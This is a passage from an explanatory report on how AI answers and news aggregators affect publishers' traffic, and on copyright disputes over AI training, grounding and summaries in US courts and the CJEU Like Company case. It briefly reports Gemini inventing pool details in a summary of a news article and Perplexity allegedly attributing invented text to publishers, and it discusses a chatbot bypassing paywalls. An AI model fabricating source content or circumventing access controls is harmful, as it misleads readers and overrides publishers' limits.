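An experiment with Newscron, a Swiss news app, suggests that longer snippets make readers less likely to visit the publisher's site. Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues describe it in *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments*. For two weeks in spring 2012, whenever one of the 2,057 iPhone users chose a story, the app showed a snippet of random length, between 98 and 343 characters, from the start of the article, with a button that led to the publisher's site. When there was only one article about the story, people pressed the button 71.7% of the time after a 98-character snippet, 62.1% after 196 characters and 55.4% after 294. Going up to 343 characters made no clear difference (54.9%).

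Dellarocas and colleagues had expected very short snippets to do badly too, because readers wouldn't know what they were getting, but that didn't happen in this range. A headline and 98 characters, about the length of a short sentence, seem to have been enough for people to decide whether they were interested, and any more text gave some of them all they wanted. People were also less likely to open local, international and business stories than stories about technology, sport or entertainment. The researchers guess that with the first three kinds of story, people often want to know that something happened but don't care about the details.

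The result reversed when several articles about the same story appeared together. Readers were then more likely to choose an article with a longer snippet or a picture. This fits what happened to Axel Springer. Publishers might all get more clicks if every snippet were short, but each does better by showing more than its competitors.

The Newscron experiment doesn't contradict the findings from Spain. People had already found the story in the app before they saw the snippet, so changing its length could affect only whether they went on to the article. Suppose that 100 people see a long snippet and 55 open the article, but only 20 of them would have found it without the app. The publisher has gained 35 visits from the app, even though a shorter snippet might have brought it another 17. (The 20 is invented for illustration.)

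By 2016, many Google results pages included knowledge panels (boxes of facts about a person, place or thing) and short direct answers to questions, as well as snippets. Much of this added material came from Wikipedia. *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) tested the effect of this Wikipedia content with a browser extension that secretly removed it from Google's results, much as the later AI Overview experiment removed overviews.

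In the first study, 22 people from a university used the extension for two to three weeks. Google accounted for 84.5% of their visits to Wikipedia. Google also seemed to benefit from Wikipedia's links. People clicked on something on 26.1% of results pages when those links were available, compared with 14.0% when the extension had hidden them, though the difference was only marginally significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals.

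The first study was too small to show whether the panels reduced visits to Wikipedia, so McMahon and colleagues ran a second one with 224 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants used Google to look up information on topics such as films, celebrities and travel. Searches led to a visit to Wikipedia 11.1% of the time with the panels and answers, and 20.5% of the time without them. The ordinary Wikipedia link was on the page in both cases, so the panels and answers cut visits by almost half. The exact proportion is uncertain because the study covered only 438 searches, on topics the researchers chose, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

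Wikipedia received less credit as well as fewer visits when the panels and answers were in place. Asked where they had found their information, 52% of participants named Google and 22% named Wikipedia, compared with 9% and 34% without the panels and answers.

### What newspapers choose to cover

Aggregators may also change what newspapers publish. *News Aggregators and Competition Among Newspapers in the Internet* (Jeon and Nasr, 2016) models newspapers that decide how much quality to provide on each of many issues, and an aggregator that links to the best article on each one. The aggregator takes some readers away from the newspapers' home pages, but it also sends readers to articles in newspapers they wouldn't otherwise have read. Chiou and Tucker note that an earlier version of the model called these effects business stealing and market expansion.

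A simplified example shows how an aggregator can raise the quality of news. Suppose there are ten issues in the news and two newspapers, each of which can afford to cover five of them well. If each reader sticks to one newspaper, neither newspaper gains much by covering different issues. With an aggregator, a newspaper that covers the same five issues as its rival has to share the links. If it covers the other five, it gets all the links for those, including clicks from people who normally read the rival. The aggregator's readers then have ten well-covered issues instead of five.

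Jeon and Nasr found that an aggregator encourages newspapers to specialise. It also tends to make a newspaper respond to a better rival by investing more in quality, when it would otherwise tend to invest less. Overall quality is likely to rise, but the newspapers' profits can go up or down, because the aggregator's front page keeps some of their readers.

The Spanish data fit both parts of the model, since people with Google News read more articles and visited home pages less. But the benefit to quality depends on the aggregator linking to the newspaper that did the reporting. Calzada and Gil cite a study by Cagé and colleagues of 84 French news outlets in 2013, which found that half of the news produced online was copied and pasted. If an aggregator sends people to a copy, the newspaper that paid for the original gets little in return.

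### From links to answers

The studies of Google News mostly found that aggregators bring publishers more visits than they take away. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn against expecting the same of AI answers, because an AI Overview can satisfy people before they reach the source page.

Another reason for caution is that the Spanish studies compare a country that has an aggregator with one that doesn't. Many people wouldn't have found the articles without Google News, so even a modest rate of clicking was a gain. A Google results page shows links with or without an AI Overview, so the overview does little to help users discover sources. Knowledge panels also appeared alongside existing links, and the results look similar. Panels and direct answers cut visits to Wikipedia by 46%, and AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 38%.

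The finding that aggregators increase visits doesn't carry over to AI answers that appear above a list of links. Neither does the gain for small outlets, which depended on people opening articles from newspapers they didn't normally read. Few people will open an article if the answer already contains the article's information. Jeon and Nasr's prediction of better journalism fails for the same reason. A newspaper that specialises in Plymouth's finances gets no reward for it if an AI assistant passes on its findings and nobody clicks, unless someone pays it in another way.

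People will probably also click less when an AI assistant shows them more. Newscron tested snippets of only up to 343 characters, but the Wikipedia study suggests the same effect for complete answers. Sources will probably lose credit too, since people named Google as their source even though the Wikipedia link was on the same page.

The AP case is the best counterexample, because people read a complete short story on Google and still went on to other news sites. But they were browsing the news, whereas someone who asks what a storm cost usually stops once they have the number. People who read an AI answer to a broader question, such as how Plymouth is coping with its budget, might be more likely to go on to other sites, as the AP readers did. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit's discussion communities gained comments after AI Overviews launched, which would fit this pattern if the finding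 holds up.

Germany's lesson applies only to sources with competitors. If one national newspaper refuses to let an AI answer system use its report of an election, the system can use another newspaper's, and the reader may never notice. Axel Springer kept its headlines and links, but a source that withdraws completely from an AI answer would probably lose those too. If the Plymouth Independent is the only outlet with the storm's cost, however, no other outlet can replace it in the answer, so withholding the figure would at least give people who want it a reason to visit the site.

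Chatbots could still act like aggregators for some questions. A resident who would never have searched for news about the Select Board might ask a chatbot why the town is short of money, see the Plymouth Independent named in the reply and open the article. The paper would then gain a visit it would not otherwise have had, as happened with Google News in Spain. None of these studies shows how often that happens with chatbots.

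## When US copyright law treats an answer as a substitute

Economists count a visit as replaced if the person would have made it without the answer. The test in US copyright law is narrower and considers whether a copy takes the place of something the author owns. Copyright in a news article covers its wording but not the news in it. An AI answer system can therefore draw thousands of visits away from a newsroom without infringing its copyright, and it can infringe even when the newsroom loses no visits.

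### Fair use and the fourth factor

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work and to distribute copies. Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was
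4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or has a different purpose from the original. The two factors are linked because a copy with a different purpose is less likely to replace the original.

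Lost sales count under the fourth factor only if the copy acts as a substitute. In a 1994 case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court noted that a scathing theatre review may destroy demand for a play without replacing it. By contrast, in 1985 the Court ruled against The Nation, a political magazine that had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and quoted about 300 words from them. Time magazine, which had bought the right to print the first excerpt, then cancelled the deal and withheld $12,500. The Nation lost even though it had quoted a tiny part of the book and was free to report the facts in it.

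Lost licence fees can also count as market harm. This reasoning risks being circular, because any unpaid use could be treated as a lost fee. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, therefore considers only fees from licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

Judges also assess each use separately, as the US Department of Justice stressed in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI. An AI company might copy an article to train a model, copy it again to ground an answer, and reproduce some of it in the answer. Judges can find some of these uses fair and not others.

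### Facts are free to take

In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the leading case on facts, a publisher of regional phone books copied listings from Rural, a Kansas phone company, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court still ruled against Rural, holding that nobody is the author of a fact and that listing names in alphabetical order is not original. It also rejected the idea that the work of collecting facts earns a copyright in them.

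This rule is harsh for journalism, because collecting facts is much of what a newsroom pays for. Someone had to follow Plymouth's Select Board to learn that the blizzard cost $2.5 million, but copyright gives the Plymouth Independent no rights to that figure. The opposite rule would be worse, because a newspaper that owned the figure could stop a rival from investigating it or a resident from repeating it at a town meeting.

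Copyright protects an author's original selection and arrangement of facts as well as the exact wording, so a summary can infringe even if it changes most of the words. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a company sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The Second Circuit found that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the structure of the articles so closely.

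### What users of three earlier services received

Google scanned more than 20 million library books, mostly without asking the authors, and let anyone search them. A search showed up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page long. Google made it hard to piece a book together from these by showing the same snippets when a search was repeated and never showing some parts of every book. Google showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where one snippet might be all that someone wanted. After weeks of work, researchers working for the authors could recover no more than 16% of a book.

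The Second Circuit ruled in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) that both the search function and the snippets were fair use. The court accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. It gave the example of a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds "1921" in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. An economist would call that substitution, but the judges didn't count it because the student had taken a historical fact. In a passage that the US Department of Justice quotes, they said such losses generally concern "interests that are not protected by the copyright". The same reasoning applies to the resident who wants to know what the storm cost.

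*Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) was about a paid service that told companies what the press was writing about them. Meltwater copied news articles and sent its clients a headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the opening and another extract around the client's search term. These extracts made up between 4.5% and 61% of the AP articles in the case. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine, but its clients opened the articles only about 0.08% of the time. Judge Denise Cote, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, found that the service replaced AP's stories instead of leading people to them. Meltwater had also avoided the licence fees that some of its competitors paid.

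The low click rate helped AP because it undermined Meltwater's defence. It probably wouldn't have been enough for AP to win if Meltwater had written its own short summaries, since Meltwater would then have copied much less of AP's text.

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and turned the speech into searchable text. For $500 a month, subscribers could search for a word, watch clips of up to ten minutes, and save or share them. On appeal, Fox News challenged only the clips, not the search function. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit accepted that the clips were somewhat transformative, since they helped people reach material they would otherwise have struggled to find. But most news segments are short, so ten minutes usually gave subscribers everything they wanted from Fox. The court also reasoned that TVEyes's success showed people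 would pay for such a service, and that Fox was entitled to that revenue.

All three services copied whole works, and the outcome depended largely on how much of those works they then showed to users. AI answers don't fit this pattern well, because an answer to a factual question may satisfy people as completely as Meltwater's reports did while showing them less of the original text than Google Books would.

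### Training claims

In a training claim, the plaintiff objects to the copies a developer made to build a model, regardless of what the model later produces. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the first such case that a federal appeals court has ruled on, though Ross's system only found existing passages rather than writing new ones.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross wanted to build a competitor that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions. Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that the writers rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. Ross showed its users only passages from the opinions, which nobody can copyright,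 and never the headnotes.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use for a jury to decide, but later reversed course and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the third factor favoured Ross because the public never had access to the headnotes. The fourth factor went against Ross. Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, reports that Bibas considered both the existing market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data.

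The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and nearby states, upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about an aspiring competitor that used the material for a very similar purpose. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court described the use as "minimally transformative at best". Ross had appealed a ruling on only part of the case, so the rest can now go back to the trial court.

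In stating the holding, Montgomery-Reeves stressed direct competition and similar purpose. The court also counted against Ross the rapidly developing market for licensing headnotes as training text, but Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes too far in reading the decision as a rule that training isn't fair if a licensing market exists or is emerging. The judges also emphasized that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in those cases soon.

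Two judges in California ruled on generative models within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and ruled that it was fair use. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, only that it would help people write competing ones. Alsup said they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for 'Fair Use' of Copyrighted Material* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) explains that the ruling didn't excuse those copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and Mills reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The court had ruled the training fair use before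 Anthropic settled, though the payment is sometimes treated as a price for training.

### Market dilution

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company but disagreed with Alsup about market harm. If a model trained on biographies lets anyone produce a readable new one in an afternoon, thousands of new biographies could reduce sales of the old ones without copying a sentence from them. Chhabria called this harm market dilution and thought it should count under the fourth factor. He rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching children to write, because teaching children doesn't let one person produce endless competing books with almost no effort. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the market dilution argument and had no useful evidence for it.

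The US Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in a report the month before. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't, and that a flood of competing works could harm the market even if none of them copied a particular original. The report doesn't bind courts.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disagrees. It argues that training is generally fair use and that copyright has never protected authors from competition by works that don't copy theirs. It also worries that only the richest companies will be able to build models if developers need licences. The US Department of Justice made similar arguments in its 2026 filing, and accused Chhabria of treating training and output as one use. It said that under Chhabria's logic, Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, would have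 owed Hemingway money for every book she later wrote.

The Didion example has the same weakness as Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren, since one novelist can't flood a market. The objection about similarity is more serious. Courts normally ask whether a new work resembles the protected parts of the original, but the dilution theory doesn't require that resemblance. According to the Justice Department, Chhabria appeared to acknowledge that no court had ever decided a case on this theory.

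Dilution matters to sources because it is the closest copyright law has come to the economic idea of substitution. It would let a publisher cite readers it lost to text that copied nothing. But it fits mass-produced articles about Plymouth better than a single sentence about the storm, because that sentence competes with the article only by stating the article's most useful fact.

### Claims about the answer itself

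A copyright claim over an AI assistant's answer has to show that the answer copies protected expression. Two rulings from Manhattan suggest when a summary may do so. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, over short bullet-point summaries of its articles. He found that the summaries differed too much from the originals in style, length and sentence structure.

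That November, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast and The Atlantic, had sued over what they called substitutive summaries. The publishers said these longer answers kept much of an article's wording and organisation and left little reason to read it. Cohere replied that the summaries only reported facts. McMahon thought the publishers' examples could be similar enough to infringe, but she didn't decide whether Cohere had infringed or whether fair use would excuse it.

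Both judges compared text, so a summary isn't unlawful just because it replaces the article for readers. If a system retold Thys's article in the same order, with the same emphasis and some of the same phrases, the Plymouth Independent might have a claim. The claim would be weak if the system listed the $2.5 million, the $4.4 million winter total and the lost police cruiser in three bullet points, even though most readers would have little reason to open the article.

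The suits against Perplexity test grounding more directly, because the company's main product searches the web and writes answers from what it finds. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued in October 2024, emphasizing Perplexity's invitation to "skip the links". Encyclopaedia Britannica, the Chicago Tribune and the New York Times filed their own suits in 2025. The plaintiffs object that Perplexity copies their pages and that its answers reproduce or closely paraphrase them. Some also bring trademark claims, saying that Perplexity attributed invented text to them. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the Dow Jones suit or move it to California, but the ruling concerned where the case belonged, not fair use.

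Grounding may be harder to defend than training. A model learns general patterns from billions of pages, whereas a grounded system retrieves Thys's article because it answers the resident's question, which is also why a reader would open it. The Copyright Office said in its 2025 report that grounding is less likely to be transformative when it summarizes retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it links to them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI litigation. It argued that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

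AI companies have a good argument that copyright law allows a system to read an entire article to state one fact from it. The Second Circuit let Google copy whole books for its search because users saw so little of the text, and the same reasoning should apply to these systems.

### The evidence in the New York Times case

Judge Stein may be the first to rule on much of this for news. His court is hearing about a dozen suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together, including those of the New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and the Center for Investigative Reporting. On September 4, 2026, the two companies and the news publishers asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts aren't in dispute. PPC Land reported on the filings in detail.

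The publishers say the companies copied articles at several stages, including training, grounding and output. But they asked Stein to rule only against Microsoft on grounding and output, because a dispute over sanctions against OpenAI has to be settled first. OpenAI asked for a ruling that training and Browse, ChatGPT's web-reading function, are fair use.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how rarely its models repeat an article word for word. Its brief describes four tests:

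| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim copies |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, with over 68,000 outputs | OpenAI's side | No verbatim copies |
| Over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | OpenAI's side | 2.3% of the targeted text on average |
| Over 250 million prompts, some to models the public can't use | Publishers' experts | Partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

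The publishers' own experts found similar rates in the conversation logs, so the two sides largely agree that word-for-word copying is rare. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI compares its figures with the 16% that researchers extracted from Google Books.

The 24 copies were found among 20 million conversations of every kind, most of which presumably had nothing to do with news. The count therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT copies when someone asks about a newspaper's reporting, which is the rate that matters to the newspaper. Even at 24 in 20 million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. Most importantly, a search for verbatim text misses close paraphrase, which the publishers complained about in the Cohere case, and answers that state the facts in new words.

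On traffic, OpenAI relied on Avi Goldfarb, an economist who analysed data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times has kept growing and passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. The publishers cited records in which Microsoft had found that people clicked through to the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. The size of the drop is blacked out in the public version of the filing.

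These findings may both be true. People might click less from a chatbot and still visit the Times just as often, if many of them are subscribers who go straight to its site. Both findings also share weaknesses with earlier research. People choose whether to adopt ChatGPT, so Goldfarb's result depends on how well the analysis separated ChatGPT's effect from its users' habits. The comparison of Copilot with Bing may involve different questions, as Pew's comparison of searches did. A randomised experiment like Agarwal and Sen's would be better evidence than either. We also can't infer much from a well-known paper like the Times about a small site that depends on people finding it through search.

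The publishers also quoted the head of Cloudflare, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI was crawling 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. Some of that crawling gathers training text, so these ratios don't measure how many visits the answers replaced.

The publishers argue that they don't have to prove lost visits. Fair use is a defence, so in their view OpenAI and Microsoft must show that the copying didn't harm an existing or potential market. They also claim market dilution. By their calculation, OpenAI's technology can write a million 500-word news articles for about $6,800, or less than a cent each. They cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

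OpenAI has a separate defence for some of the copies Browse made. In March 2023, it announced that a site could block its browsing agent with two lines in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper didn't fully block the agent until April 2024. OpenAI says that the Times, by not doing so sooner, permitted the copies made in between. It also says that over 96% of the allegedly infringing Browse copies involved only short extracts from Bing, and that ChatGPT never requested the page in those cases.

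The US Department of Justice gave OpenAI limited support, focusing on training and saying that particular answers could be judged case by case. But it also said that an answer which competes with an article without closely resembling its protected parts causes no harm that copyright law recognises. If Stein agrees, the publishers' evidence of lost clicks will count only where the answers also copied the articles' protected parts. The department openly promotes the government's interest in American leadership in AI, so its filing is better read as one side's argument than as a neutral guide to the cases.

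The publishers then lost a piece of evidence. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded one of the main studies they cited without disclosing it. OpenAI asked the court on September 23 to strike the study. The court granted the motion on October 6, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. OpenAI doesn't name the study there, so it's hard to judge how much the publishers' case relied on it. Undisclosed funding is a good reason to give a result less weight, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

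Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reports that the Times says the California rulings don't apply, because the authors in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books. The Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead, which would make Google Books and TVEyes central. In October the publishers opposed the fair use motions, and Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they accused the companies of wanting to copy entire articles freely.

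Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on November 6 and had not ruled on fair use by November 11, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The EFF was among those supporting OpenAI. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, also describes the training question as unsettled. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits in November.

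### What a small newsroom could sue over

The Plymouth Independent would have a good claim against a system that reproduced Thys's article, and an arguable one against a system that retold it closely from beginning to end. It would have to register the article with the Copyright Office before suing on either claim. If it registered too late, it would usually have to prove its actual losses, which for one article might be a few dollars in missed donations. Since 2024, news sites have been able to register a month of updates in one application, which makes registration more practical for a staff of three, but a federal lawsuit would still be far beyond the means of most small newsrooms.

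Most answers, like most of those in the McGill audit, don't copy that much. They can still draw readers away from an outlet, but the outlet would have little basis for a copyright claim.

Other US laws fill only a small part of this gap. In 1918 the Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival agency from taking its fresh news and selling it to newspapers. This "hot news" doctrine survives in a few states, but later rulings have narrowed it severely. In 2011 the Second Circuit refused to apply it to a website that quickly republished investment banks' stock recommendations. The United States also has no equivalent of the EU's separate right for press publishers.

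Some publishers have tried antitrust law instead. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. It argued that Google uses its power over search to make publishers supply content for AI answers, since a site that refuses risks losing its search traffic. The complaint concerns lost visits and bargaining power, so it doesn't depend on whether an overview copied anyone's sentences. But because it relies on Google's dominance in search, a similar claim would be much harder to bring against a smaller chatbot company that took the same facts.

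If the courts reject market dilution and treat grounding as fair use, an AI answer system could report every fact the Independent publishes, as long as it wrote its own sentences. Any readers the newspaper lost as a result wouldn't count as harm under copyright law.

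## How the European press publishers' right applies to AI answers

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets press publishers control how online services copy their publications and make them available to the public. American newspapers lack this right. It is a related right, which exists alongside copyright, and a publisher can rely on it without owning the copyright in each article. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how the right applies to chatbots. The case, Like Company v Google, was the first about AI and copyright to reach the Court, according to IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025).

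### What Article 15 covers

Only publishers established in an EU member state hold the right, so the Plymouth Independent doesn't have it, even if someone in Paris asks a chatbot about the storm. The publication must be mainly journalistic, inform the public about news or other topics, appear regularly under one title, and be under a publisher's editorial control. This definition covers a local news site but not a forum thread. Protection lasts about two years.

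The right applies to "online use" by "information society service providers", which are companies that run online services such as search engines and news aggregators. It doesn't cover links, "individual words or very short extracts", or private or non-commercial use by individual readers. The directive sets no maximum length for an extract. Like copyright, Article 15 doesn't protect facts.

Before the Hungarian case, the main dispute over Article 15 was about payment. In May 2026, in a case brought by Meta, the Court held that Italy's version of the right, which gives the communications regulator a role in negotiations between publishers and platforms, may be compatible with EU law (Rosati, 2026, *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case in 2025, thought the right was meant to do more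 than let publishers forbid unpaid use, according to a CJEU press release.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including a free, ad-funded one that covers the area around Lake Balaton. On July 21, 2023, that portal published a 579-word article about Kozsó, a singer who had dreamed for more than 20 years of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), which Google funded, says the article contained details that few other outlets had reported.

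Someone later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article in Hungarian. Gemini described critics who feared that the dolphins wouldn't adapt, and a special pool that would be 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and hold 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The figures were also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Bonadio and colleagues nevertheless describe the summary as accurate.

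Like Company sued Google in Hungary, claiming that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on Article 15 and claimed no copyright in the articles. heise online's *AI training with protected works becomes a case for the ECJ* summarises the arguments. Like Company said that the answers went beyond very short extracts, and that its consent to appear in search engines didn't cover any further distribution. Google said that Gemini had only mentioned some of the facts.

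The Hungarian court described the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's page, according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). The Hungarian court asked the CJEU four questions, two about training and two about answers.

An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). It doesn't bind the Court, though AFP's *IA* (2026) notes that the judges usually follow such opinions and expects a judgment within about six months. The case was still under deliberation in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Once the Court rules, the Hungarian court will apply its interpretation to the dispute.

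### Why Szpunar set training aside

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training because he considered them hypothetical. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also concluded that training isn't an online use of a press publication, so Article 15 wouldn't cover it anyway.

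The dates support his view of the evidence, at least for the dolphin article. Bonadio and colleagues point out that the training data for the relevant version of Gemini ended in February 2023, five months before the article appeared. At the hearing in March 2026, a judge asked whether models might still memorise and repeat other texts. Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, reports that Google's lawyer couldn't completely rule this out but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

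Szpunar still addressed training in general, finding that it involves copying protected works but that an exception for text and data mining usually permits this. Text and data mining means analysing text or data automatically to find information such as patterns and trends. Szpunar placed two limits on the exception, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers must have lawful access, which rules out using pirate sites or getting around technical protections. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out, for this purpose. He thought that even a notice in a site's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers could reliably understand it.

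Legal scholars disagree about whether training copies anything. Bonadio and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because a model stores statistical patterns instead of the wording of articles, while *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) concludes that it may. If a publisher hasn't opted out, Szpunar's approach leads to much the same result as Bonadio's, because the exception permits the copying.

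### Fetching the article

Szpunar reached a different conclusion about grounding. In his view, Gemini makes an online use of a news article when it fetches the article to answer a question, so Article 15 applies. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, had criticised a line of questioning by Szpunar at the hearing and argued that training and grounding need separate analysis, which the opinion gives them.

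A grounded system may copy the whole article into temporary storage before it writes an answer. That copy can infringe the publisher's right if the system bypassed a paywall or an effective block on scraping to get the page, but the temporary copy alone doesn't infringe if the page was open to everyone.

Paywalls matter here because Rijo treats unlawful access and copying in the answer as two separate ways to infringe. On that reading, a chatbot that gets around a paywall could infringe even if its answer contains only one fact. The publisher still wouldn't own the fact, but it could object to how the chatbot obtained it. The Plymouth Independent and Like Company get no such protection because anyone can read their pages.

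It is less clear whether ignoring robots.txt counts as bypassing an effective technical measure. The file can express an opt-out from training, but it doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it. The press release gives a paywall as its example of such a measure and doesn't mention robots.txt. If ignoring the file doesn't count as bypassing a measure, a site that relies on it could object only to what the answers copy.

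Google argued that publishers who leave articles open implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this, partly because Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes him as writing that blocking these crawlers "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Leaving a page open may therefore show only that the publisher wants to appear in search results.

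### When the reader no longer needs the article

If the chatbot had lawful access, whether it infringes depends on its answer. Under Szpunar's test, an answer reproduces the article if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that the reader no longer needs the original. Whether the reader still needs the article matters only as a measure of how much expression the answer has taken, so an answer that makes the article unnecessary by stating its facts in a new form doesn't infringe.

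Suppose a newspaper in an EU country had published Thys's article. If a chatbot told a resident that the storm cost $2.5 million, the newspaper would have no claim, even if the resident never opened the article. It would also have no claim if the chatbot used one distinctive phrase but left out most of the story, because the reader would still need the original. The newspaper would have its strongest claim if an answer retold the whole article with its structure and phrasing still recognisable. Rijo notes that changing the words doesn't automatically make an answer lawful.

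US judges consider substitution under the fourth fair use factor when deciding whether to excuse copying, whereas Szpunar uses it to decide whether an answer is a reproduction at all.

The right to make a publication available to the public has a further condition. According to the CJEU, a chatbot generally infringes this right when its answers to questions about an article systematically show the article's expression to that same extent. One unusually close paraphrase would probably not be enough. Gathering evidence could therefore be burdensome for a small publisher, which would have to ask the chatbot many questions and keep the answers.

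Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Cornelißen notes that Szpunar doesn't specify those measures, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with the original.

The dolphin summary probably doesn't meet the test. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought Like Company's only example didn't appear to infringe. The invented details about a pool can't reproduce the article's expression, because the article never mentioned a pool. But a reader who trusted the summary would have had no more reason to visit the site than if it had been accurate. Article 15 protects the publisher's investment in its article and isn't designed to deal with false claims about what the article said.

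Both sides can find support in the opinion. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) emphasised the risk that Gemini's answers pose to the company. Google's spokesperson, quoted by AFP, emphasised that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information and said that publishers have many controls.

### Objections from scholars

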